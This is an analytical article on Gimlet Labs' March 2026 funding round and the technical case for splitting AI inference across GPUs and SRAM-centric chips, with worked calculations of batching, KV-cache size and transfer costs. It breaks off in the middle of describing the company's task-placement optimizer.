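# Gimlet Labs' $80 million Series A and its cloud for running AI agents on mixed chips

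## What did Gimlet Labs announce in March 2026?

On March 23, 2026, Gimlet Labs announced that it had raised $80 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms. The San Francisco company runs artificial intelligence (AI) models for other companies in data centers that combine several kinds of chips. Most AI computing takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), especially Nvidia's. Gimlet's software splits up a model's work and sends each piece to the kind of chip that should handle it best.

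Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round. In its press release, Gimlet Labs (2026) named Factory, Eclipse, Prosperity7 and Triatomic as the other investors and said it had raised $92 million in total, including $12 million from a seed round led by Factory. A seed round is a smaller round that typically pays for a startup's first product. Gimlet planned to spend the new money on hiring and on quickly expanding its cloud for "frontier labs", the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

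Gimlet did not disclose its valuation in the Series A, so the size of the new investors' stake is unknown. In September 2026, the company raised another $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* reports that this was 16 times the last valuation recorded by PitchBook, a database of private deals, which implies an earlier valuation of roughly $190 million. If that was Gimlet's value right after the Series A, the new investors got more than 40% of the company for their $80 million, which would be a very large stake for such a round. The PitchBook figure may therefore exclude the money raised in the Series A or predate it.

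### Why delay matters more for agents

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short units that are often parts of words, and it normally writes them one after another. In a chat, a person asks a question and the model answers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. It calls a model, uses the answer to run a program or fetch a document, gives the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is done.

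Two common measures of speed in this business are latency, the time a user waits for a response, and throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users.

In a chat, lower latency helps little beyond a certain point, because a model that writes 50 tokens per second is already faster than most people read. *Announcing Gimlet's Series A Raise* points out that agents have no such limit, since software can act on text as fast as it arrives and agents increasingly pass their output to other agents. Waiting times also add up, because agents often need dozens of model calls and tool uses in sequence, according to Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B*.

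For example, a coding agent might fix a bug in 40 model calls, which must run one after another because each depends on the result of the one before. In this hypothetical case, the model writes 500 tokens per call, and two seconds of other work, such as running a test, follow each call. The example leaves out the time the model needs to read its input.

| Model speed (tokens per second) | One answer | Model time, 40 calls | Other work | Whole task |
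|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 s | 400 s | 80 s | 8 min |
| 150 | 3.3 s | 133 s | 80 s | about 3.5 min |
| 500 | 1 s | 40 s | 80 s | 2 min |

A ten-second wait that a chat user would hardly mind adds up to almost seven minutes of waiting for the model when an agent does the task. The model in the last row of the table is ten times as fast as the one in the first, but the task finishes only four times as fast because the tests take as long as before. The more time an agent spends on other work, the less it gains from a faster model.

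Agents also produce more text than chats do, though how much more is unclear. At its launch in October 2025, Gimlet Labs said agents produce 5 to 15 times as many tokens as traditional chat models. Five months later it wrote of "orders of magnitude", which taken literally means at least a hundred times. It gave no source for either figure.

Speed is valuable, but providers do not make every model fast because reducing latency also reduces throughput. A chip serves many users at once by processing their requests in a batch. A larger batch yields more tokens in total from the same electricity, but each user gets them more slowly. The right balance depends on the job. In *Investing in Gimlet*, Raghuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that a voice assistant needs low latency above all, bulk processing needs throughput, and a coding agent has to balance both with cost. They are partners at Andreessen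 Horowitz, the venture firm that led the September round. Gimlet aims to improve this tradeoff. Asgar and colleagues write that the industry can already deliver high throughput or low latency, but that delivering both together is difficult.

### From Pixie Labs to Gimlet

Gimlet's five founders are Zain Asgar (the chief executive), Michelle Nguyen, Omid Azizi, Natalie Serrino and James Bartlett. Eclipse dates the company to 2023 and describes it as a spin-out of a Stanford research project. Asgar is also an adjunct professor of computer science at Stanford. *Zain Asgar*, a biography from the podcast publisher TWIML AI, lists earlier jobs as a GPU architect at Nvidia and an engineering lead at Google AI.

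The five had worked together at Pixie Labs, which Asgar co-founded and ran. Pixie made observability software, which engineers use to monitor running programs and find out why they fail. New Relic, a larger company in the same field, bought Pixie in 2020. According to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo’s Investment in Gimlet* (2026), Nguyen designed Pixie's core system for moving data and its interface for developers, and Azizi designed the part that collected data from running machines. Serrino and Bartlett were founding engineers at Pixie, and Serrino was also a founding engineer at Observe, another observability startup.

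This background suits the software half of Gimlet's business, which is largely coordinating many machines that depend on one another. Asgar also has some knowledge of the chips from working at Nvidia. But the biographies from Menlo and TWIML AI include nothing about building or operating data centers, which had become part of Gimlet's business by March 2026.

The company worked out of public view until October 22, 2025, when it launched its product and announced the $12 million seed round. Its angel investors included Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of Intel; Dylan Field, chief executive of the design software company Figma; and Raghu Raghuram, former chief executive of VMware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs launches with $12M to port AI agents across chips* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Intel CEO-Backed Startup Seeks Role as an AI Chip Matchmaker* (2025) also reports Tan's investment. *Gimlet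 Labs*, a company profile by the analyst firm Sacra, lists two angel investors whom neither news report mentions.

Some of these backers have other interests in Gimlet's success. Tan runs a company whose chips Gimlet's software supports, and which gains if customers stop running everything on Nvidia's. Raghuram later became a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and was on Gimlet's board by the time that firm led the September round (Gimlet Labs, 2026). Such ties are not unusual in venture capital, but they make an endorsement from one of Gimlet's investors weak evidence about the product.

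Bloomberg Law summarized Gimlet's pitch at the launch as "the VMware of the AI era". VMware's software caught on in the 2000s because it let companies get more work out of the servers they already had. Gimlet proposed to do something similar for AI chips, which were scarce but, by its account, often partly idle. Its software would move models to other chips without requiring customers to rewrite anything, split agents into components and run each component on suitable hardware. Gimlet said its mission was to make AI workloads ten times more efficient, which would give customers either better performance at the same cost or the same performance at a lower cost.

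Between October and March, Gimlet went from promoting mainly efficiency and spare capacity to selling speed to the largest AI developers. In March it wrote of "the Inference Speed Wars", its internal name for the billions that model providers were spending to make agents respond faster. The October post listed Nvidia, Intel and AMD as supported chipmakers, and the March release added ARM, Cerebras and d-Matrix. Cerebras and d-Matrix make accelerators that keep much of a model's data in fast memory on the chip, and companies buy them mainly for speed. In October Gimlet was inviting developers to join a waitlist for a hosted service. In March it said it managed data centers itself because of their unusual mix of hardware, though customers could still install the software in their own data centers.

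### The claims about revenue, customers and speed

Along with the funding, Gimlet said that it had eight-figure revenue, that it had won two very large customers, and that its technology ran models 3 to 10 times faster for the same cost and power.

Eight figures means at least $10 million and less than $100 million. Gimlet did not say whether it meant one year's revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or everything it had earned since 2023. The figure dates from October 2025, when Gimlet gave it at its launch. In the March release, Gimlet Labs wrote that it had "emerged from stealth five months ago with eight-figure revenues", and it gave no newer figure. The trade magazine CRN nevertheless presented the number as a new disclosure, writing in *AI Inference Software Startup Gimlet Labs Raises $80M In Series A Funding* that the company "now has" such revenue. Revenue had very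 likely grown by March, given the new customers, but nothing that Gimlet published at the time shows by how much.

The October revenue figure shows that some companies would pay for Gimlet's software or services, but it is also poor evidence of demand for the combination of GPUs and fast-memory chips at the center of the March announcement. When Gimlet first reported the figure, it listed only Nvidia, Intel and AMD as supported vendors, and it described its customers as Fortune 500 companies and AI providers without naming them.

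Gimlet Labs wrote that it had tripled its customer base since the launch. On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *Multichip inference cloud startup Gimlet Labs receives $80M* (2026) reported, from an interview Asgar had given to TechCrunch, that the customer base had doubled in the last four months. Both statements can be true because they cover different periods. If Gimlet had ten customers at its launch on October 22, for example, it would have had fifteen in late November and thirty on March 23. That requires 50% growth in the first month, which is plausible for a company that has just gone public with its product. It is also possible that somebody misspoke or rounded. The discrepancy matters less than the starting number, which Gimlet has not disclosed. If it started with only a few customers, it would still have a small customer base after tripling it.

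Gimlet said in its release that its new customers included "one of the top three frontier labs" and "one of the top three hyperscalers", but it named neither. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud computing companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In its blog post, Gimlet called the customers only a top frontier lab and a hyperscaler. The post also states, unlike the release, that Gimlet was running proprietary frontier models, and that developers do not typically entrust such work to outside inference providers. If so, the relationship involved a good deal of trust, since a lab's unreleased model weights are among its most valuable property. The post does not give the scale of the work, which could be anything from a trial on a few machines to a large contract.

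The speed claim comes in several versions, and the differences between them are not trivial:

- In the release, Gimlet promises a speedup of 3 to 10 times with both the cost and the "power envelope" unchanged, and it extends the promise to the largest frontier models. The power envelope is the amount of electricity that the system may draw.
- In the blog post, the same multiple applies to frontier models of more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) with large context windows, meaning that they can take in very long inputs. Here Gimlet holds only power constant and does not mention cost.
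- Asgar, in the release, speaks of "an order of magnitude better performance per watt" for customers.

Holding power constant is easier than holding cost constant. A specialized chip may use little electricity but be expensive to buy, so a system could be ten times faster within the same power limit and cost far more. A customer might accept that if they are short of electricity, but not if they are short of money.

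"Speed" is ambiguous too. It can mean the tokens per second that one user receives or the output of the whole system, and only the second translates directly into performance per watt. An operator can speed up each user's answers on ordinary GPUs by serving fewer users at a time, which reduces total output. A multiple such as 10X is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many users the system was serving, which model it ran, and which GPUs and software it was compared with. Neither the release nor the blog post gives any of these details. At this stage, the range of 3X to 10X was the company's summary of its own results, and CRN and SiliconANGLE reported it as such.

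Asgar told TechCrunch that large gains are possible because existing hardware generally runs at 15% to 30% efficiency, which means the industry wastes "hundreds of billions of dollars" on idle resources. Perfect use, which nobody achieves, would make a chip running at 30% about 3.3 times as productive and a chip running at 15% about 6.7 times as productive. The tenfold improvement that Asgar named as the goal therefore cannot come from filling idle time on the same chips alone. At least part of it has to come from chips that do certain jobs better than GPUs do, and Gimlet's case for mixing hardware depends on those gains.

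The meaning of the percentage has since changed as investors repeated it. 645 Ventures, which joined the September round, writes on its *Gimlet Labs* page that existing hardware is in use "only 15 to 30 percent of the time". This differs from the earlier claim because a chip can be busy all day and still reach only a fraction of its peak output, for instance because it keeps waiting for data from memory. Idle chips and busy chips that run below their peak need different remedies.

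Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research with no stake in the round, told SiliconANGLE on the day of the announcement that data center operators want this kind of innovation. He said Gimlet now had to win users' confidence by running their workloads faster, more cheaply and with less energy "without breaking anything".

### Menlo's case for investing

Menlo Ventures published its reasons for investing on the day of the announcement. Tim Tully, the partner behind the investment, wrote that the firm had been looking for some time for the place "where agents will run". He argued that a single agent task may chain together dozens of model calls, document searches and uses of tools, and that these steps have different bottlenecks. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads its input, memory speed limits how fast it writes its output, and the network limits how fast the agent can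 call an outside tool. Tully concluded that no single chip handles all three efficiently.

He then describes the available hardware. GPUs remain the best choice for heavy work in large batches, while chips from Groq, Cerebras and d-Matrix respond much faster. Demand for ordinary processors (CPUs) is growing because they run the tools and coordinate the steps, and owners of older GPUs are finding new uses for them instead of retiring them. In Tully's view, this mixed fleet "is ready" and lacks only the software to make it work as one, which Gimlet supplies. Developers can bring models written in common frameworks, such as PyTorch, without rewriting them. Tully also had confidence in the team because he had known Asgar since his own time at the data software company Splunk, had watched him build Pixie, and valued the same team's choice to work together again.

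The weakest step in this argument is the claim that only software is missing. But in its own post of the same day, Gimlet Labs describes building a new type of data center because the accelerators had never worked side by side before. Its engineers had to connect machines that nobody had designed to communicate, cope with chips that give off heat in different ways, and solve problems of "literal plumbing". If mixed hardware requires all this, Menlo was investing in a business that needs much more capital than a software company does.

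A second doubt is whether the largest AI builders would need Gimlet. Abhishek Shukla of Prosperity7, another Series A investor, said in the release that these builders were all coming to see that one kind of chip would not be enough. Even if he is right, they employ some of the best systems engineers in the world, and Sacra lists as a risk to Gimlet that such customers could write the coordinating software themselves. Menlo's post does not address this risk. It relies instead on the statement that top frontier labs are already pairing the two types of chips and using Gimlet to coordinate them, although Gimlet claimed only one such lab.

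Menlo's other investments help explain its interest in Gimlet. It presented Gimlet as the latest of its bets on AI infrastructure, and listed earlier investments including the database companies Pinecone and Neon (which Databricks has since bought), OpenRouter, Unstructured and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic is a frontier lab, the kind of company Gimlet wants as a customer, so Menlo's stake in it probably helped the firm understand what such labs need. The stake also gave Menlo a second way to profit if inference becomes cheaper. It is not evidence that Anthropic is the lab in Gimlet's announcement, and Menlo's post does not link the two.

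## Why run one AI model on several kinds of chip?

The technical basis of Gimlet's business is Tully's claim that no single chip does all of an agent's work efficiently. He is right about the mismatch, since a language model puts two very different loads on a chip while answering a single request, and GPUs suit one much better than the other. It is less clear that a second kind of chip is the best remedy, because the chips with the fastest memory have very little of it, and moving work between chips takes time.

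### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model's parameters, or weights, are arranged in a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which researchers often use as a test case, has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately.

The model handles a request in two phases:

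1. In **prefill**, it processes all the tokens of the input together. In every layer it computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, two lists of numbers that later tokens need in order to refer back to it. It stores them in the KV cache (KV is short for key-value). Prefill ends with the first token of the answer.
2. In **decode**, it writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each new token it goes through all the layers again, compares the token with the stored keys, combines the stored values accordingly, and adds the token's own key and value to the cache. It cannot start on a token before it has finished the previous one.

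Without the cache, the model would recompute the keys and values of the whole text for every new token. The cache avoids that arithmetic, but the chip has to read both the cache and the weights from memory at each step.

The important quantity is arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Suppose Llama 3 70B stores each parameter in one byte, so its weights take up 70 GB. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), or 140 billion operations. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can read 3.35 TB per second from its memory, according to the hardware table used for the cost estimates in *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (Asgar, Nguyen and Katti, 2025). The H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

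For a single user in decode, the H100 needs 21 milliseconds per token to read the weights and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units work less than 1% of the time. An H100 with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no faster. Nvidia's newer B200 reads 8 TB per second, which raises the limit to 114 tokens per second. Actual speeds are lower because both limits leave out the KV cache and all other delays.

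In prefill, arithmetic is the bottleneck instead. With an input of 4,096 tokens, the H100 still needs to read each weight only once, which again takes 21 milliseconds, but it has 4,096 times as much arithmetic to do. That arithmetic takes at least 0.58 seconds, so the memory is idle most of the time.

### What batching recovers

Batching uses much of the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. Once a chip has read a weight, it can apply it to fifty users' tokens almost as quickly as to one user's. But each user needs a separate KV cache because their texts differ. A decode step therefore takes roughly as long as reading the weights once and every user's cache once.

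The table applies this to a B200 running the same model. Each user has 4,096 tokens of context, whose cache takes 1.34 GB at 16 bits per number. The figures assume memory bandwidth is the only limit.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 8.9 ms | 112 | 112 |
| 8 | 81 GB | 10.1 ms | 99 | 793 |
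| 32 | 113 GB | 14.1 ms | 71 | 2,270 |
| 64 | 156 GB | 19.5 ms | 51 | 3,280 |
| 90 | 191 GB | 23.8 ms | 42 | 3,770 |

In the table, going from one user to eight multiplies the total tokens per second by seven and slows each user by about 12%. Going from 64 users to 90 adds only 15% to the total and slows each user by 18%. Ninety users also fill the B200's 192 GB of memory. Even with unlimited memory capacity, the total could not exceed about 5,960 tokens per second, because the chip has to read 1.34 GB of cache for every token it writes.

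Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, measured this plateau on H100s, using models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and batch limits from 1 to 512. Total output at first grew almost in proportion to the batch, then flattened well before the memory was full, while the delay for each user kept growing. To find the cause, they recorded GPU activity during each operation in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The feed-forward layers and other large matrix multiplications used the hardware better as the batch grew. Attention did not, because it does nearly the same number of calculations per byte at any batch size, and it eventually used up the memory bandwidth. These models are small by current standards, but the explanation does not depend on their size.

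Long inputs make the plateau come much sooner. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated the limits for a system of eight GPU-like chips running Llama 3 70B. With 4,000 tokens of context, a lone user could get 486 tokens per second, while a full system could produce 48,000 in total, or 43 per user. With 128,000 tokens of context, a lone user could still get 378, but a full system's total fell to 1,500, again at 43 per user. Batching multiplied output by about 100 with the short context but by only 4 with the long one. A coding agent that reads a large codebase is much closer to the long-context case, so the problem is worse for the customers Gimlet most wants.

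### Fast memory is small

One way around the bottleneck is to use faster memory. GPUs keep weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor. SRAM is a faster type of memory that chipmakers can build into the processor, beside the arithmetic units. It takes up far more space per byte, so even a large chip holds little of it. Every processor has some SRAM, but the "SRAM-centric" chips from Cerebras, Groq and d-Matrix keep the model's weights there.

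The figures for d-Matrix's Corsair card come from *CORSAIR* (Bhoja, 2025), a talk by the company's co-founder and chief technology officer. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* gives the figures for Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip made from an entire silicon wafer.

| Chip | Main memory for weights | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Chips or cards needed for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 1 |
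| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | 24 ms | 1 |
| d-Matrix Corsair | 2 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 0.013 ms | 35 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | 2 |

A Corsair card has about 19 times the bandwidth of a B200 but about 1% of the fast memory. A model that fits on one GPU would need 35 cards just to hold its weights, with no room for the KV cache. Those cards would fill more than four servers and could draw up to 21 kilowatts. Each card also has 256 GB of ordinary memory, enough for the whole model, but that memory delivers only 0.4 TB per second. A single card reading the weights from it could generate fewer than six tokens per second, far fewer than even an H100.

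Adding up the bandwidth of 35 cards also overstates their speed. In principle, they could read the 70 GB in 13 microseconds, enough for 75,000 tokens per second. But if all the cards work on each layer together, they have to combine their results several times per layer before continuing. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each for systems of more than 16 chips. Over 80 layers, this adds 360 microseconds per token and lowers the limit to about 2,700 tokens per second. They calculate 1,200 tokens per second for a system of 32 GPU-like chips. So with a similar number of chips, nearly 40 times the bandwidth per chip would little more than double the speed.

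The real gap could be larger or smaller. Bhoja gives delays of 0.115 to 0.65 microseconds for links within a server, which is shorter than assumed, and 2 microseconds for links between servers, which is longer. According to the slides, "Collective latency is drowning out FLOPS", meaning that exchanges between chips take so long that arithmetic speed hardly matters. Smaller models avoid much of this delay, so the talk presents them as the future of agents.

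Davies and colleagues also conclude that designs based on DRAM, such as HBM, produce more total tokens per dollar and per watt than SRAM-based designs, which are faster for each user. They call this a tradeoff that only a new memory technology can remove. All four work at Nvidia, whose main products use DRAM, and their results are calculated, with only a brief check against real hardware. Their study also compares systems that each use one kind of chip and focuses on decode, so it does not rule out Gimlet's idea of giving the SRAM chips only the parts of the work that need their speed and are small enough to fit.

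### What Google's hardware paper recommends

In its March release, Gimlet Labs said that "homogeneous hardware has hit a wall in latency and power efficiency". It listed a Google paper as a resource and described it as being about "how LLM inference is hitting an efficiency wall". A reader could easily conclude that Google's researchers recommend mixing chips.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, January 2026) does support the diagnosis, calling current AI chips a "mismatch" for decode. Ma and Patterson point out that nobody has yet designed a GPU or a Google TPU solely for running language models. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Language models use shorter numbers, so this comparison shows the trend better than the size of the gap.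 The price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory became much cheaper.

The second problem they describe is communication. Large models need many chips, which exchange small messages very often during decode. The delay before a message arrives then matters more than the link's bandwidth, whereas supercomputer networks for training prioritize bandwidth.

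Their remedies are new hardware:

- flash memory stacked like HBM, with about ten times its capacity, for weights and other data that rarely change
- processors placed close to the memory, on separate dies
- memory and processor stacked on top of each other
- networks designed for short delays.

They do not propose combining existing chips from different makers. Under the heading "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient", they write that Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM, but language models soon outgrew the SRAM and both companies later had to add external DRAM. This is an argument against using such chips alone, and Gimlet could fairly answer that it pairs them with GPUs for this reason.

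Ma and Patterson note that prefill and decode often run on different servers already. They also ask how best to map a model onto a system with many types of memory, which is close to the problem Gimlet works on, but they leave the question open. The extra links in a mixed system could even worsen the communication delays that Ma and Patterson want to reduce. Gimlet can cite the paper as evidence of the problem, but it needs other evidence for its own solution.

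### Where to split the work

The idea of separating the phases is older than Gimlet's product. *Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the idea from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, found that token generation leaves arithmetic units underused even with good batching and does not need the newest GPUs. It proposed running prefill and decode on separate machines, of the same or different types, and sending the KV cache from one to the other. Engineers call this disaggregation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it has since become part of production software.

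Separating the two phases helps even if all the chips are identical. When one GPU handles both, a long prefill, such as for a large document, delays every user whose answer is already in progress. Using separate machines avoids this delay and lets engineers choose a different batch size for each phase.

Using different chips is a further step, and the early evidence for it is mixed. In October 2025, Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Splitting LLM inference across different hardware platforms*, summarized the Splitwise tests of Nvidia's H100s and older, cheaper A100s. Using H100s for both phases gave the best throughput for a fixed amount of power, while using A100s for both gave the best throughput for a fixed budget. Combining H100s for prefill with A100s for decode was best by neither measure but did well on both, making it a good compromise for an operator short of both money and power.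 These two GPUs are much more alike than a GPU and an SRAM-centric chip, so the tests are weak evidence about the more varied mix of chips that Gimlet uses.

Engineers can also divide decode itself. Stratechery explains that decode alternates between attention and a feed-forward step in every layer. Attention reads a KV cache that is separate for each user and grows with the text, while the feed-forward step reads fixed weights shared by the whole batch. An operator could keep the caches on GPUs, which have room for them, and the feed-forward weights on chips with fast SRAM. Asgar said in Cerebral Valley's *Gimlet is Making AI Infrastructure 10X More Powerful* that operators can do this and can also place different layers on different hardware.

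This finer split requires far more frequent communication. Splitting prefill from decode moves a large amount of data once per request. Splitting attention from the feed-forward part moves a few kilobytes twice per layer, or 160 times for every token of Llama 3 70B. At the 2 to 4 microseconds per message that Bhoja gives for network links between servers, the messages alone take 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds per token. That hardly matters at 50 tokens per second, when each token takes 20 milliseconds. But high speeds are the reason to buy SRAM chips, and at 1,000 tokens per second the messages would take up a third to two thirds of the available time.

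A third approach uses speculative decoding and keeps the large model whole. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model then checks them together. Drafting is slow, sequential work limited by memory speed, while checking resembles prefill because it handles several tokens at once. At one byte per parameter, a draft model with one or two billion parameters can fit in the SRAM of a single Corsair card, so the shortage of fast memory matters much less for drafting.

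Finally, an operator can move tool calls and other steps that don't use a large model to CPUs. In their 2025 paper, Asgar and colleagues tested their method on a voice agent, and it placed everything except the language model on CPUs. This is sensible but saves little, because the language model accounted for most of the cost and few operators would have run a web search on GPUs anyway.

### The cost of moving the cache

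Dividing prefill from decode means sending the KV cache across a network. The same paper gives a formula for its size:

KV cache size = 2 × layers × model width × (KV heads ÷ attention heads) × input tokens × batch size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model, which is 8,192 for Llama 3 70B. The model has 64 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. They share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the cache eight times smaller than if each head had its own set. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one token needs 2 × 80 × 8,192 × (8 ÷ 64) × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. An input of 32,768 tokens needs 10.7 GB. An H100 that already holds the 70 GB of weights would not have enough memory left for this one user.

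Asgar and colleagues write that a link of 200 to 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) is enough for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, depending on the Llama model. They set two targets for interactive use: the first token should appear within 250 milliseconds, and each later token within 20. Their formulas require the prefill chips to send the cache within the first interval and the decode chips to receive it within the second. For the 10.7 GB cache, this gives:

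| | Time allowed | Rate with one GPU | Rate per GPU with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending (prefill) | 250 ms | 344 Gbps | 43 Gbps |
| Receiving (decode) | 20 ms | 4,295 Gbps | 537 Gbps |

The sending side stays within the paper's range, but the receiving side exceeds it even if eight GPUs share the load. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve the rates, to 268 Gbps for each of the eight GPUs. So by the paper's formulas, the statement is true for some configurations but not this one.

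The receiving formula is stricter than a real system needs, because it assumes that the whole cache must arrive between the first token and the second. Patel and colleagues instead sent each layer's part of the cache as soon as it was ready, while prefill continued with the next layer. For long inputs, this leaves plenty of time. Prefill of 32,768 tokens takes at least 4.6 quadrillion operations, or about two seconds on one B200 at 16 bits, and a link of about 42 Gbps can move the cache in that time. Prefill speed is the more serious difficulty, because two seconds is eight times the target for the first token. Meeting that target would take at least nine B200s working on the same input at full efficiency. The network is adequate for one request at a time, but it has to carry proportionally more when a system processes several long inputs together.

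If the transfer does not overlap with prefill, the cache takes 0.2 seconds to cross a 400 Gbps link and 0.4 seconds to cross a 200 Gbps one. Few people would notice this delay in a chat. But an agent that makes 40 calls in a row would wait an extra 9 to 17 seconds if the system sent the full cache each time. A system that keeps the cache on the decode chips between calls can avoid most of that wait by sending only the part for the new input.

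The published measurements are encouraging but cover short inputs. In a poster about Splitwise, Patel and colleagues report that transfers added less than about 0.8% to total time on average. Asgar and colleagues cite the same work as showing a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The poster plots transfers of up to 2,048 tokens, and coding agents often handle inputs ten or more times as long.

Mixing vendors adds some work because their chips arrange the cache differently in memory. Gimlet converted the cache from the Nvidia B200's layout to the Intel Gaudi 3's in 20 to 50 microseconds. Moving the data can be harder. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet sometimes has to route data through the CPU to get it from an Nvidia chip into an AMD chip's memory. The company tries to overlap the transfer with other computation, because "unless you can hide the latency, performance degrades very rapidly".

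Dividing the work between different chips also reduces flexibility. Summarizing long documents keeps the prefill chips busy, while writing long answers keeps the decode chips busy, so some hardware sits idle when customers switch from one to the other. Splitwise handles this with a third pool of machines that can do either job. That is easy with identical GPUs but harder with an SRAM-centric chip, which is a poor substitute for a GPU when prefill demand rises.

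### Is most AI hardware idle?

Asgar attributes idle resources to mismatched hardware. In the Cerebral Valley interview, he said that if everything runs on one type of chip, some part of the chip is always too large for the job. He put utilization at "somewhere between 10% and 50% depending on who you ask", without naming a source, and calculated that at 20%, only $140 billion of $700 billion in spending goes to useful work. He has also put hardware efficiency at 15% to 30%.

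Measurements in *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) support that explanation. During decode with large batches, GPUs used less than 20% of their arithmetic capacity for most of each step while reading from memory at a high rate. Yet on average, 62% to 88% of the GPU's processing units were active, depending on the test, so the chip would have looked busy to an operator who checked only whether it had work. The study also found short gaps between steps when the GPU was idle, and attributed them to the CPU that prepares the next step.

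In the B200 example with 90 users, arithmetic takes about 6 of the 24 milliseconds in each step, or a quarter of the time, which is within Asgar's range. But the chip is holding as many users as its memory allows and using all of its memory bandwidth. The buyer needs that bandwidth for decode, so it would be wrong to count three quarters of the chip's price as waste.

Low utilization can therefore have several causes, and most of them do not call for a second kind of chip. If chips have no work, their owner needs more customers or better scheduling. If the chips wait for the CPU between steps, better software can shorten the gaps. Even the wait for memory can be addressed on a single GPU. Recasens and colleagues mention chunked prefill, which cuts long inputs into pieces and processes them alongside other users' decode steps to use the spare arithmetic units. Disaggregation does nearly the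 opposite, running prefill and decode on separate chips.

Moving decode to a separate group of identical GPUs stops the two phases from interfering with each other, but leaves the decode GPUs' arithmetic units just as underused. A chip with less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth can help. In the time it takes to read one byte, a B200 can do about 280 16-bit operations, and a Corsair card about 16 8-bit operations. Decode needs about two operations per byte of weights for each user in the batch, so a Corsair card has roughly the right balance for eight users. Its owner pays for much less unused arithmetic capacity, but has to pay for SRAM instead, and needs a lot of it unless the model is small.

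## How does the software choose a chip for each step, and does it save money?

Gimlet's software must choose a chip for each step of an agent's work. In a July 2025 paper, Asgar and colleagues described a method for finding the cheapest assignment of steps to chips that still meets a deadline. The approach is reasonable, and other researchers use similar ones, though some of the paper's formulas contain mistakes. The savings are much less certain. They come from a model, and the best arrangement in the paper's figures changes depending on how one counts the cost of a chip.

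### An agent as a graph of tasks

The paper's main example is a voice agent that turns a spoken question into text, passes the text to a language model, searches the web if the model's output calls for more information, and turns the answer back into speech. The paper represents the agent as a graph. Each task is a node, and an arrow connects two tasks if one needs the other's output. A node can contain a smaller graph, so the planner can split a language model call into prefill and decode and place them on different chips.

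For every task and every type of hardware, the planner estimates how long the task would take:

time = largest of (amount of each resource needed ÷ the chip's speed at it) + fixed delay + communication delay + synchronization delay

The resources are compute, memory and bandwidth. Only the slowest counts, because a chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time. When an H100 writes one token of Llama 3 70B for a single user, the first term is the 21 milliseconds it needs to read the weights. The other terms include the time spent starting a program on the chip, sending data between devices, and waiting for other chips that share the task. Operators can measure all of these instead of calculating them.

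The communication term decides whether a split is worthwhile at all. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) combined measured times for prefill on Nvidia's A100 and decode on a rack of Groq chips with calculated transfer times. The split was faster for most practical workloads, even over a 25 Gbps Ethernet link. But a rack of Groq chips may cost far more than the time it saves is worth, so the planner also needs a formula for cost:

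cost = sum of (amount of each resource used × its unit price on that chip) + weight × communication delay

This formula includes only the cost of the capacity a task uses, but a chip's owner pays for the whole chip. In the H100 example, more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity sits idle, and the formula leaves out the cost of that idle capacity unless the unit prices already include it. It can therefore hide the waste that the paper's method is meant to reduce. *Mélange* (2024), which also searches for the cheapest mix of GPUs that meets a latency target, avoids this by counting whole GPUs. If a task needs a tenth of a GPU and nothing else can use the rest, the cost is still that of one full GPU.

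The planner then chooses x, the share of each task that goes to each type of hardware. It minimizes:

total cost = sum over all tasks and hardware types of (x × cost) + λ × sum of the time by which tasks miss their deadlines

The number λ is the price of lateness. A low λ lets the planner miss a deadline when that saves enough money, and an infinite one forbids it. The solution also has to satisfy these constraints:

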